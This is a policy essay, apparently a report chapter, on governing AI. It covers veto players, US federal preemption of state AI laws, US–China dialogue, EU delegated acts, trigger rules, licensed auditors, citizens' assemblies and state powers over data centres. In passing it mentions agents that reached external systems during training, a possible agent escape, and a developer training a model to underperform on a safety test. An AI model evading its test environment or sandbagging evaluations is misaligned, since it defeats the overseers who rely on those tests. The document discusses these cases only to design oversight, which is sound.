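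The Social Security experiment partly supports this, because people were more willing to pay for a benefit five years away than for one 40 years away. But Healy and Malhotra found that presidents gained no votes even from preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. These projects made up about 45% of preparedness spending and prevented about as much damage per dollar as the rest.

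A benefit has to be visible as well as quick to win votes. Mass layoffs would be highly visible, so a government facing re-election would probably offer quick payments to people who had lost their jobs. It would have much less reason to renegotiate a cloud contract or buy a public stake in data centres, even if doing so early would save money later.

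## Does divided authority prevent effective rules?

Even a far-sighted government would need other people's consent to govern AI. An American president needs Congress to pass a law, party leaders in Congress need their committee chairs' support, and none of them can decide what the EU or China does.

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart and as each becomes more united internally.

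Suppose AI rules run from 0 (none) to 10 (strict licensing), and the current rules are at 2. Each player accepts any change that brings the rules closer to what it wants. A player that wants 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, and one that wants 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6, so the two can agree only on rules between 2 and 6. If a third player wants 3, the range shrinks to between 2 and 4. A fourth that wants 5 makes no difference, because it prefers everything in that range to the current rules. But a fifth that wants 1 would accept only weaker rules, so no change can pass.

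Adding a veto player can never widen the range of possible changes. How much it narrows the range depends on how far the new player's views are from everyone else's. In a 1999 study of labour laws in Western Europe, Tsebelis found that coalitions whose parties disagreed more passed fewer significant laws.

Veto player theory explains what governments can do, but not what they want to do. Tsebelis counts Britain's Westminster system as having one veto player, yet Britain still has no AI law. The EU passed its AI Act even though the European Parliament and the member governments both had to agree. Veto players also make existing laws harder to repeal. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months because the next president could revoke it alone.

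### Five approvals or ten attempts

If a bill needs five independent approvals and has an 80% chance of getting each, its chance of passing is 0.8^5, or 33%. If ten jurisdictions each have only a 10% chance of passing their own rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

Both results assume that the decisions are independent. If four of the five approvers belong to one party and always vote together, the bill's chance rises to 64%. If all ten jurisdictions follow the same party or the same lobbyists, the chance that at least one acts falls towards 10%. The two outcomes also differ in value, because the bill would cover the whole country, while on average only one jurisdiction in ten would have a rule.

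The 10% is close to a real figure. States enacted about 12% of their AI bills in 2025 (131 of 1,134), according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This rate is per bill, not per state, and some of the 131 laws were presumably minor.

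If Congress has a 33% chance of passing a rule and ten states can also try, the chance that at least one of them passes a rule is 77%. If Congress preempts state rules before agreeing on its own, the chance drops back to 33%.

### Committees and agencies in Washington

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. That leaves them four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Winning both chambers removed some veto players but left Trump, the one whose views on AI regulation are furthest from theirs.

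Committee chairs can hold up bills too. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. A panel would reduce the number of people able to block a bill if it took over the committees' authority over AI, but not if it could only hold hearings.

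Divided authority can also produce contradictory policies. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, while the Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese companies it links to China's military. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list.

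A single AI regulator could prevent some of these contradictions. But overlapping agencies give the public more than one chance of getting a response. For example, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic while Congress was still circulating drafts.

### What the states have done

California's frontier-AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and creates an office to oversee developers.

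Illinois has also passed laws on particular uses of AI. It banned AI therapy in August 2025, and since January 2026 it has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

### Attempts to override the states

A federal statute can override state law, but an executive order mainly directs federal officials. Most attempts to override state AI laws since the Senate's 99–1 vote have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

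| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order set up a task force to sue states and denied some broadband money to those with "onerous" AI laws | No court has ruled on its legal theory |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
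| June 2026 | A House draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| 1 July 2026 | The FTC proposed to treat state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | No court has ruled on its legal theory |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One sponsor is rewriting it to keep stricter state laws |

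The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal standard and override weaker ones, an approach she calls "floor preemption". Obernolte has not signed on, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

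The administration may have influenced states without preempting their laws. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier-AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the industry group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

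### Fifty sets of rules or one

The industry's best argument is that state laws can contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes an example that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave at a debate. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that companies could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers argued that these differences are especially costly for small businesses, and that some services might leave states where complying becomes too difficult.

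That is a good reason to harmonise laws on age checks, but it applies much less to laws on frontier models. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year, so they don't directly burden small businesses. A company can also meet all of California's and New York's reporting deadlines by reporting an incident within a day.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. No independent estimate supports it.

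Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, replied that states acted because Congress had not, and that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. At the doubling times discussed earlier, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow 35-fold to 512-fold in that time. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They expected companies to use the freeze in court against other state laws.

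Fiefia would nevertheless leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. But his own bill covered catastrophic risks, and he plans to reintroduce it. These positions are consistent if state law is a stopgap, though it may be needed for some time. At the same debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

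Floor preemption would be a reasonable compromise, though courts might struggle to decide which law is more protective. If federal law gave companies ten days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter. But if a state required reports within 72 hours only when someone had died, and the federal law allowed ten days but also covered stolen models, neither law would be stricter in every respect. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring that laws be compared one duty at a time and specifying who makes the comparison.

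### Do one state's rules spread?

California's frontier law has influenced other lawmakers. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had her state's law revised to follow it more closely. Fiefia's bill used the same 10^26 threshold, a $500 million revenue threshold and a 15-day reporting period. The FRONTIER Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

Colorado's broader law, which aimed to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, has been much less successful. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025, and Colorado has since abandoned much of its own law. A narrow duty to publish plans and report accidents seems easier to copy than a law that affects thousands of employers and lenders.

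Laws on data breaches show how long state-by-state lawmaking can take. In 2002, California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. Alabama passed the fiftieth in 2018. People in every state eventually gained protection even though Congress never passed a general law, but some waited 16 years, and companies still have to deal with definitions and deadlines that vary by state.

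A state's rule can also spread through company practice. People in Texas can read a safety plan that a developer publishes for California, and if the developer changes a model to comply, customers everywhere may get the changed version. Fines and whistleblower protections don't spread this way.

### Three regimes and a dialogue

Internationally, no authority can preempt anyone, and the main regimes have different structures.

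| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI rules | One AI Act for all 27 members | State laws and a voluntary federal accord | National rules for particular services, such as chatbots and recommendation systems |
| Duties on model developers | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports for the most capable models | Safety plans and incident reports under some state laws | Security assessment and registration for many public chatbots |
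| Main enforcers | The European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other rules | States, and federal agencies using older laws | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |

The EU's regime already combines central and national authority, because 27 separate offices would struggle to find enough people able to test frontier models, while a national authority is better placed to oversee a local employer's hiring software. China's regime is more centralised, but its purpose is partly political. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", which no democracy could accept as the basis of a common standard.

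In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel mentioned earlier and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a government. A treaty negotiated by consensus would need the support of the United States, and Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

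An agreement between Washington and Beijing needs only two governments. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks in September as the two countries' first AI dialogue, though their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a White House summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing models before release, according to *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026).

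Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

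Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, but he described the scope in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes an interview in which he spoke of "any military decisions" and later of "major" operations. An automatic missile-defence system might violate the broader version but not the narrower one. VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published Joe Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

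The incident channel is limited, but it is a plausible early step. Both governments benefit if a runaway AI agent isn't mistaken for a deliberate attack, so the channel is one of the few changes that both prefer to the present situation. Rules on chips lack that shared support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

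### Which tasks need one authority?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked at the history of other international regimes. They found that a central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, and could stop governments and companies from choosing whichever forum suits them best. But it might also be slow and hard to reform, and would have difficulty combining strict rules with wide participation. They thought a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

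Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies act independently but adjust to one another. She and her colleagues compared American police forces in the 1970s and found that small and medium-sized departments usually served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, although specialised work, such as running a crime laboratory, benefited from scale. Ostrom later argued that cities and states need not wait for a global treaty before cutting greenhouse gas emissions, though she acknowledged that polluting activity could move to places with weaker rules.

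Much of Ostrom's evidence on shared resources came from farmers, fishers and foresters who could see what their neighbours were taking. AI developers can hide much more from one another and from regulators. But her police research suggests dividing authority by task, and the earlier arithmetic helps to show how, because some tasks need only one jurisdiction to act while others need all of them to.

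Efforts to contain dangerous models fail if even one jurisdiction doesn't act. If ten jurisdictions each had an independent 80% chance of preventing the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, the chance that all ten would succeed would be 11%. A release in any one of them could affect everyone. Central authority, or at least a binding agreement among the countries with frontier developers, is therefore much more valuable for containment than for rules on chatbots in schools. The claim that binding rules would mean losing the race with China also matters most for containment.

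Taxation has a similar problem, because companies can move investment and profits. More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax, partly because they fear losing them to neighbours that do. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they largely exempted American groups from its main rules after pressure from the American government. Local votes can block a data centre, but they can't prevent states and countries from competing for investment by lowering taxes.

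Divided authority slows any decision that needs everyone's consent, but it can produce the first rule sooner, as it did with California's law. When a task requires national coverage, waiting for fifty legislatures is likely to take longer than passing one federal law, as the data-breach laws suggest.

Divided authority is most useful for testing different policies. Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits of AI companies and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose their own auditors. If one state let companies choose and another assigned auditors at random, Congress could compare the results before writing a national rule. A three-year freeze on state laws would prevent that comparison.

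Divided authority also makes abuse easier to expose. The public knows how many chips the Commerce Department approved for Chinese buyers because Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records from his own party's administration. A national AI regulator would have similar power over companies and similar reasons to keep its decisions private, so Congress, the courts and the states would need enough access to check its work.

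## Can democratic decisions be made faster without losing consent?

Having to answer to legislators and courts slows a regulator down. Most proposals for faster AI rules keep these checks but change when they happen. Legislators can consent in advance by passing a law that officials apply later, or officials can act first and defend their decision afterwards.

Making a decision faster helps only if the decision is causing the delay. In the Medicare breach, 83 of the 144 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government, so even an instant decision would have saved only the other 61.

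### Delegated and implementing acts

An EU law can let the Commission add to it, or change its less essential parts, through delegated acts. Under the AI Act, the European Parliament or the member governments can block such an act within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Implementing acts settle how a law applies in practice. A committee of national officials votes on most of them, and Parliament can object but can't block them.

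Both procedures shorten the decision stage. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear power as green investments. It circulated a draft on the last day of 2021, and the act applied from January 2023. The measure took a year even though it was very controversial, compared with 39 months for the AI Act.

Parliament voted 328 to 278 against rejecting the gas and nuclear act. Rejection would have required 353 votes, a majority of all members. Unlike an ordinary law, which needs enough votes in favor, a delegated act takes effect unless enough legislators oppose it, so absent members help the Commission.

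Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the AI Act could lock institutions into rules that don't fit how AI develops. Delegated acts partly address this, because the Commission can use them to change the Act's compute threshold. It can't use them to create a licensing system or to address job losses and concentrated power, which the Act mostly leaves out.

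### Rules that start at a trigger

American stock exchanges agreed on automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and stops for the day at 20%. The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and no official had to make that decision in a panic.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The system closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it.

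An AI developer might react to a trigger in the same way, by releasing a model just before it reached the threshold. AI is also much harder to measure than a share index, which everyone can see constantly. Training compute is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so a trigger based on a model's capabilities would be more relevant, though testers may disagree about the result.

The EU's AI Act already has a compute trigger. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training, or of learning that it will, and the duties for the most capable models then apply by default. This almost removes the decision stage, but legislators consent to a formula without knowing which models it will cover, and whoever designs the measurement gains a great deal of influence.

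### Technical bodies that are already in place

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government. Ministers announced its forerunner, a taskforce with £100 million, in April 2023 and launched the institute that November. The institute published its first test results on leading models in May 2024, about 13 months after the taskforce was announced, without a new statute. A government that waits for a crisis before hiring testers will probably lose a similar amount of time.

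A standing institute mainly speeds up detection, because it can start work on a new model as soon as a developer provides it. But developers provide models voluntarily, and the institute can't stop a release. *The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, suggests letting standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives. Audits and later reviews would keep these bodies accountable.

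Voters can't remove the experts, so they depend on ministers and legislators to question them. That is difficult when test results are secret for security reasons. Expert bodies can also become too close to the industry, as described earlier.

### California's licensed auditors

California is relying on private auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state recognise some of them as "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. But from January 2029 auditors must register before they can sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws.

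Registered auditors can't check their own earlier work or take a job in which they have a financial interest. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. A developer that volunteers for an audit under SB 813 gets a modest legal benefit, since a court hearing a claim for harm can consider the audit but doesn't have to treat it as proof of care.

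OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime would add to fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The criteria for verification organisations are now due on 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than originally planned (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and the register is due on 1 December 2027, 13 months early. An executive order is a quick way to hurry officials, but this one couldn't impose new duties on companies. It asked for recommendations within 59 days, including on a "kill switch" for frontier models. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully (CBS News,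 *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

Newsom's AI safety recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). She and Jack Clark had already supported private regulators in *Regulatory Markets*. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

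Compulsory audits would speed up detection, and the 48-hour rule would speed up disclosure. But the public would then depend on private companies that need good relations with the developers they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep the laboratories happy so that the work continues. The panel therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors to developers, as the researchers did with factories in Gujarat.

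Auditors may also depend on the companies for tools. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but if OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less. A government that tests models with a developer's own AI depends on that developer in the same way.

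### Who can tell a company to stop?

None of these bodies can yet order a developer to stop. To address this, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that AI companies name the people who make important decisions, accept an outside supervisor who can halt certain actions, and publish how long they take to build and check each new generation of models.

Before releasing a model or letting agents run, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. The challenger's pay couldn't depend on a decision to go ahead. The supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Each agent would also have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date. In the Medicare case, a named owner might have noticed sooner that someone had to tell the Australian government.

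The supervisor would work inside the company but draw pay from a fund to which all the participating companies contributed. Concerns would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a set amount of compute
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

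The two published times are meant to show whether checking keeps up with building. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every 60 days and its one review team needs 90 days for each. The team can't start until the first generation is finished on day 60, so by day 360 the company has built six generations and checked three. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat such a backlog as proof of danger, because the time a review takes doesn't show how good it is. They want each company to state in advance which checks it will finish before the next step, so that outsiders can see when it breaks its own rule.

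The evidence for all this is thin. The proposal draws on fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so the list can't show how often such arrangements succeed. Some failed. Switzerland's financial regulator, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

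A company could publish names and times next week without anyone's permission. The power to stop would need a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring it into force only once enough companies had signed, and they accept that a signatory could still withdraw or move its work elsewhere. Voters would have no say unless a legislature later made the arrangement law, which Rosenbacke and colleagues think is necessary for lasting oversight.

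### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This can speed up the decision stage, because a legislator with doubts may agree to try a measure for two years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in about six weeks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

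Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and repeatedly extended it until November 2017. A new law then kept versions of several of the powers until the end of 2020, and parliament extended them again before making them permanent in 2021. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

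Expiry dates do sometimes end emergency powers. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had lapsed by the end of March 2022. Voters could see that the worst of the pandemic was over, but terrorism has no clear end, and AI risk is probably similar. An emergency law on AI should therefore make legislators vote separately on renewing each power, with an independent report on how officials have used it.

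Sunset clauses also give companies repeated chances to end a rule they dislike. Olson's reasoning implies that companies will participate in every renewal debate, unlike most voters.

### Asking a random sample of citizens

A citizens' assembly relies on ordinary people rather than the elected representatives or experts used in the approaches described so far. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) describes assemblies of 40 to 800 people, who often spend 40 hours or more on the subject. They receive briefings, question experts and discuss the options with a facilitator. Organisers may pay them or provide childcare so that busy people can attend.

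| Process | Participants | Duration | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | 99 citizens and a chair | Five weekends | No, but parliament called a referendum |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven sessions over nine months | No; the government weakened or dropped many proposals |
| Taiwan, online scams, 2024 | 447 | One day, online | No, but a law followed within months |
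| Meta, rules for virtual reality, 2022 | More than 6,000 in 32 countries | Online discussions | No |
| Anthropic, principles for a chatbot, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Online voting | No |

Taiwan's panel was the fastest, partly because the digital ministry had a narrow question and already wanted a law. The ministry sent invitations to 200,000 random phone numbers, and the participants met in small video groups. A bigger question can take longer. Ireland held its referendum on abortion 18 months after its assembly began discussing the issue, though the public vote gave the result far more authority than a panel could.

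France is the warning. President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals "without filter" and then didn't, which angered many of the participants.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging such promises. Their Democracy Levels measure how much power a company or government has handed over:

- At level 0, it decides alone.
- At level 1, a democratic process advises it.
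- At level 2, the process produces a finished rule, which applies unless the company or government amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- At level 3, the result is binding.
- At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model.
- At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Anthropic's exercise was roughly level 1. The company trained a research model on the public's principles but used only one of the clauses for a model it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues think a higher level can be worse, because a badly informed or unrepresentative panel could bind everyone to a poor decision. A binding result can be temporary, lasting two years, for example, or until a model passes a certain test.

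Assemblies lengthen the decision stage unless someone organises them in advance. Ovadya suggests calling one every quarter and settling the exact question just before it meets. A question that came up at a random time would then wait about six weeks on average.

Critics object that a random sample has no stake in the outcome and no power to defend it. Parties, unions and campaign groups exist because people want different things, and they can keep defending a bargain after a panel would have disbanded. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how American patients, doctors and donor families argued for a decade over a formula for allocating donated kidneys before finding a compromise that most could accept. An assembly could have produced an answer much sooner, but the losers might not have accepted it.

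This is a good reason not to let an assembly replace a legislature, but it is a weaker objection to an assembly that advises the legislature, as Ireland's did after politicians had avoided the subject for years.

### AI that summarises or mediates a debate

AI could make large discussions cheaper to run by translating them, summarising them and suggesting points of agreement. The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, the members criticised the top-ranked one, and the model revised it.

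The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This result is encouraging but modest, since the mediators were other participants, not professionals. The results were not binding, and the participants had no money or jobs at stake.

What a summary leaves out also influences the result. If a government used Google's model to summarise a public debate on how to regulate Google, even a fair summary would be hard to trust. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing the original comments and comparing summaries from rival models. But if they stopped paying people to read the comments, they would depend on the companies that supplied the software.

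### When slowness helps

Enow argues that slow deliberation often finds risks that a rushed decision would miss. One of her examples is China's COVID-19 tracking apps, which confined people by mistake and gave them little chance to challenge the result. She doesn't compare enough cases to show that democracies make fewer errors overall, but the EU's AI Act supports her point. If the EU had passed it within six months, it would have lacked the rules for general-purpose models that negotiators added after ChatGPT came out.

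SB 813 also changed a great deal in the legislature. An early version would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. That would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. The final law drops the presumption, but it also drops an earlier plan for a state commission on AI safety, so not every change made it stricter.

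Long debate is most useful when a law is hard to reverse. A testing rule that expires after two years needs much less debate than a permanent grant of immunity from lawsuits.

### What happens when a model crosses the line

Suppose California passed a trigger rule in January 2027. Every month during training, and again before release, a developer would run 100 tasks in which its model attacks simulated company networks without human help. If the model completed 50 or more, the developer would have to tell the state within 48 hours and wait 30 days before releasing it. The rule would expire after two years.

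| Day | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A new model completes 54 tasks, and the hold begins automatically | Detection |
| 2 | The developer reports the result | Disclosure |
| 3 | The state assigns an auditor | Enforcement |
| 17 | The auditor runs 100 fresh tasks, and the model completes 47 | Enforcement |
| 30 | The hold ends unless the state extends it with written reasons | Enforcement |

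The table has no decision stage, because the legislature made the decision when it passed the law. The developer could still ask a court to lift the hold, and voters could remove the legislators who wrote the rule.

The two scores are compatible. A model that completes such tasks half the time would usually score between 40 and 60. It would reach 50 in at least one of two tests about 79% of the time, but in both only about 29%. The law must therefore specify whether one failed test is enough to keep the hold in place. If it doesn't, the courts will have to settle the question, much as they did with the railway commission's powers in 1897. The developer could also have trained its model to do badly on the test, which is one reason to let the auditor see the training records.

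A rule that applied only to releases would have missed the incidents of 2026, in which agents reached external systems during training and testing. Monthly tests would reveal a dangerous ability up to a month after it emerged. The law would need a second trigger, like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, for any agent that leaves its test environment.

If an agent did escape, California's proposed shutdown power could apply. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. A minor breach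 like the Medicare one probably wouldn't qualify.

The trigger would also become outdated quickly. If legislators set it at tasks four times as long as today's best model can handle, a new model would reach it in eight to 14 months at the doubling times discussed earlier. By the time the rule expired, models could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as today's. Nearly every new model would then need an audit unless someone had raised the threshold, so it would be sensible to delegate the power to raise it.

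A 30-day hold would give hospitals and banks some time to fix their networks before attackers could use the model. But the best open-weight models, several of them made by Chinese companies, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Once one of those companies published a model with the same abilities, a California shutdown order couldn't stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

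## Which public powers over infrastructure could spread the benefits?

A shutdown order controls what a developer may do with a model, but it doesn't change who owns the data centres, who can afford to rent compute, or who receives the income. Governments have other instruments for that, which differ greatly in speed and strength. The times in the table are rough estimates, based mostly on the precedents below.

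| Instrument | What it changes | Who can use it | How soon it works | How easily a later government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for land, power and water | Where companies build, and who pays local costs | Towns, counties and states | Days to months | A pause easily, a finished building hardly at all |
| Public compute | Access, and ownership of a small share | Mostly national governments | One to three years | Easily, by ending the funding |
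| Equal-access rules | Access and price | National or EU regulators | Several years | Fairly easily |
| Separating cloud companies from model developers | Ownership | Courts and legislatures | Five to ten years | Slowly, by allowing new mergers |
| Support for open-weight models | Access and price | Any public funder | Months to years | The funding easily, a published model never |
| Public stakes and wealth funds | Ownership and income | Mostly national governments | Weeks by negotiation, years by law | Easily, by selling the shares |

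### Land, grid connections and water

Texas acted fastest. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's electricity grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large power users and suspending approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres.

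Only the second pause has publicly ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but no notice lifting the grid pause had appeared by 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. The grid queue held more than 1,800 requests totaling 474 gigawatts, about five times the most power Texas has ever used at once. Many of these projects will never be built, so the grid pause delays far less construction than the size of the queue suggests.

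The pauses also had gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the August order could delay about 300 large data centres but did not cover many others. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. A governor can start or end such a pause by letter within a day, and permits resumed within two weeks of Abbott's defeat.

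A contract that Texas regulators proposed in November may matter more in the long run. It would require large users to pay the full cost of their connection equipment, pay a minimum bill and disclose their water and energy use. This would keep other customers from paying for the data centres, but it wouldn't give them any of the income.

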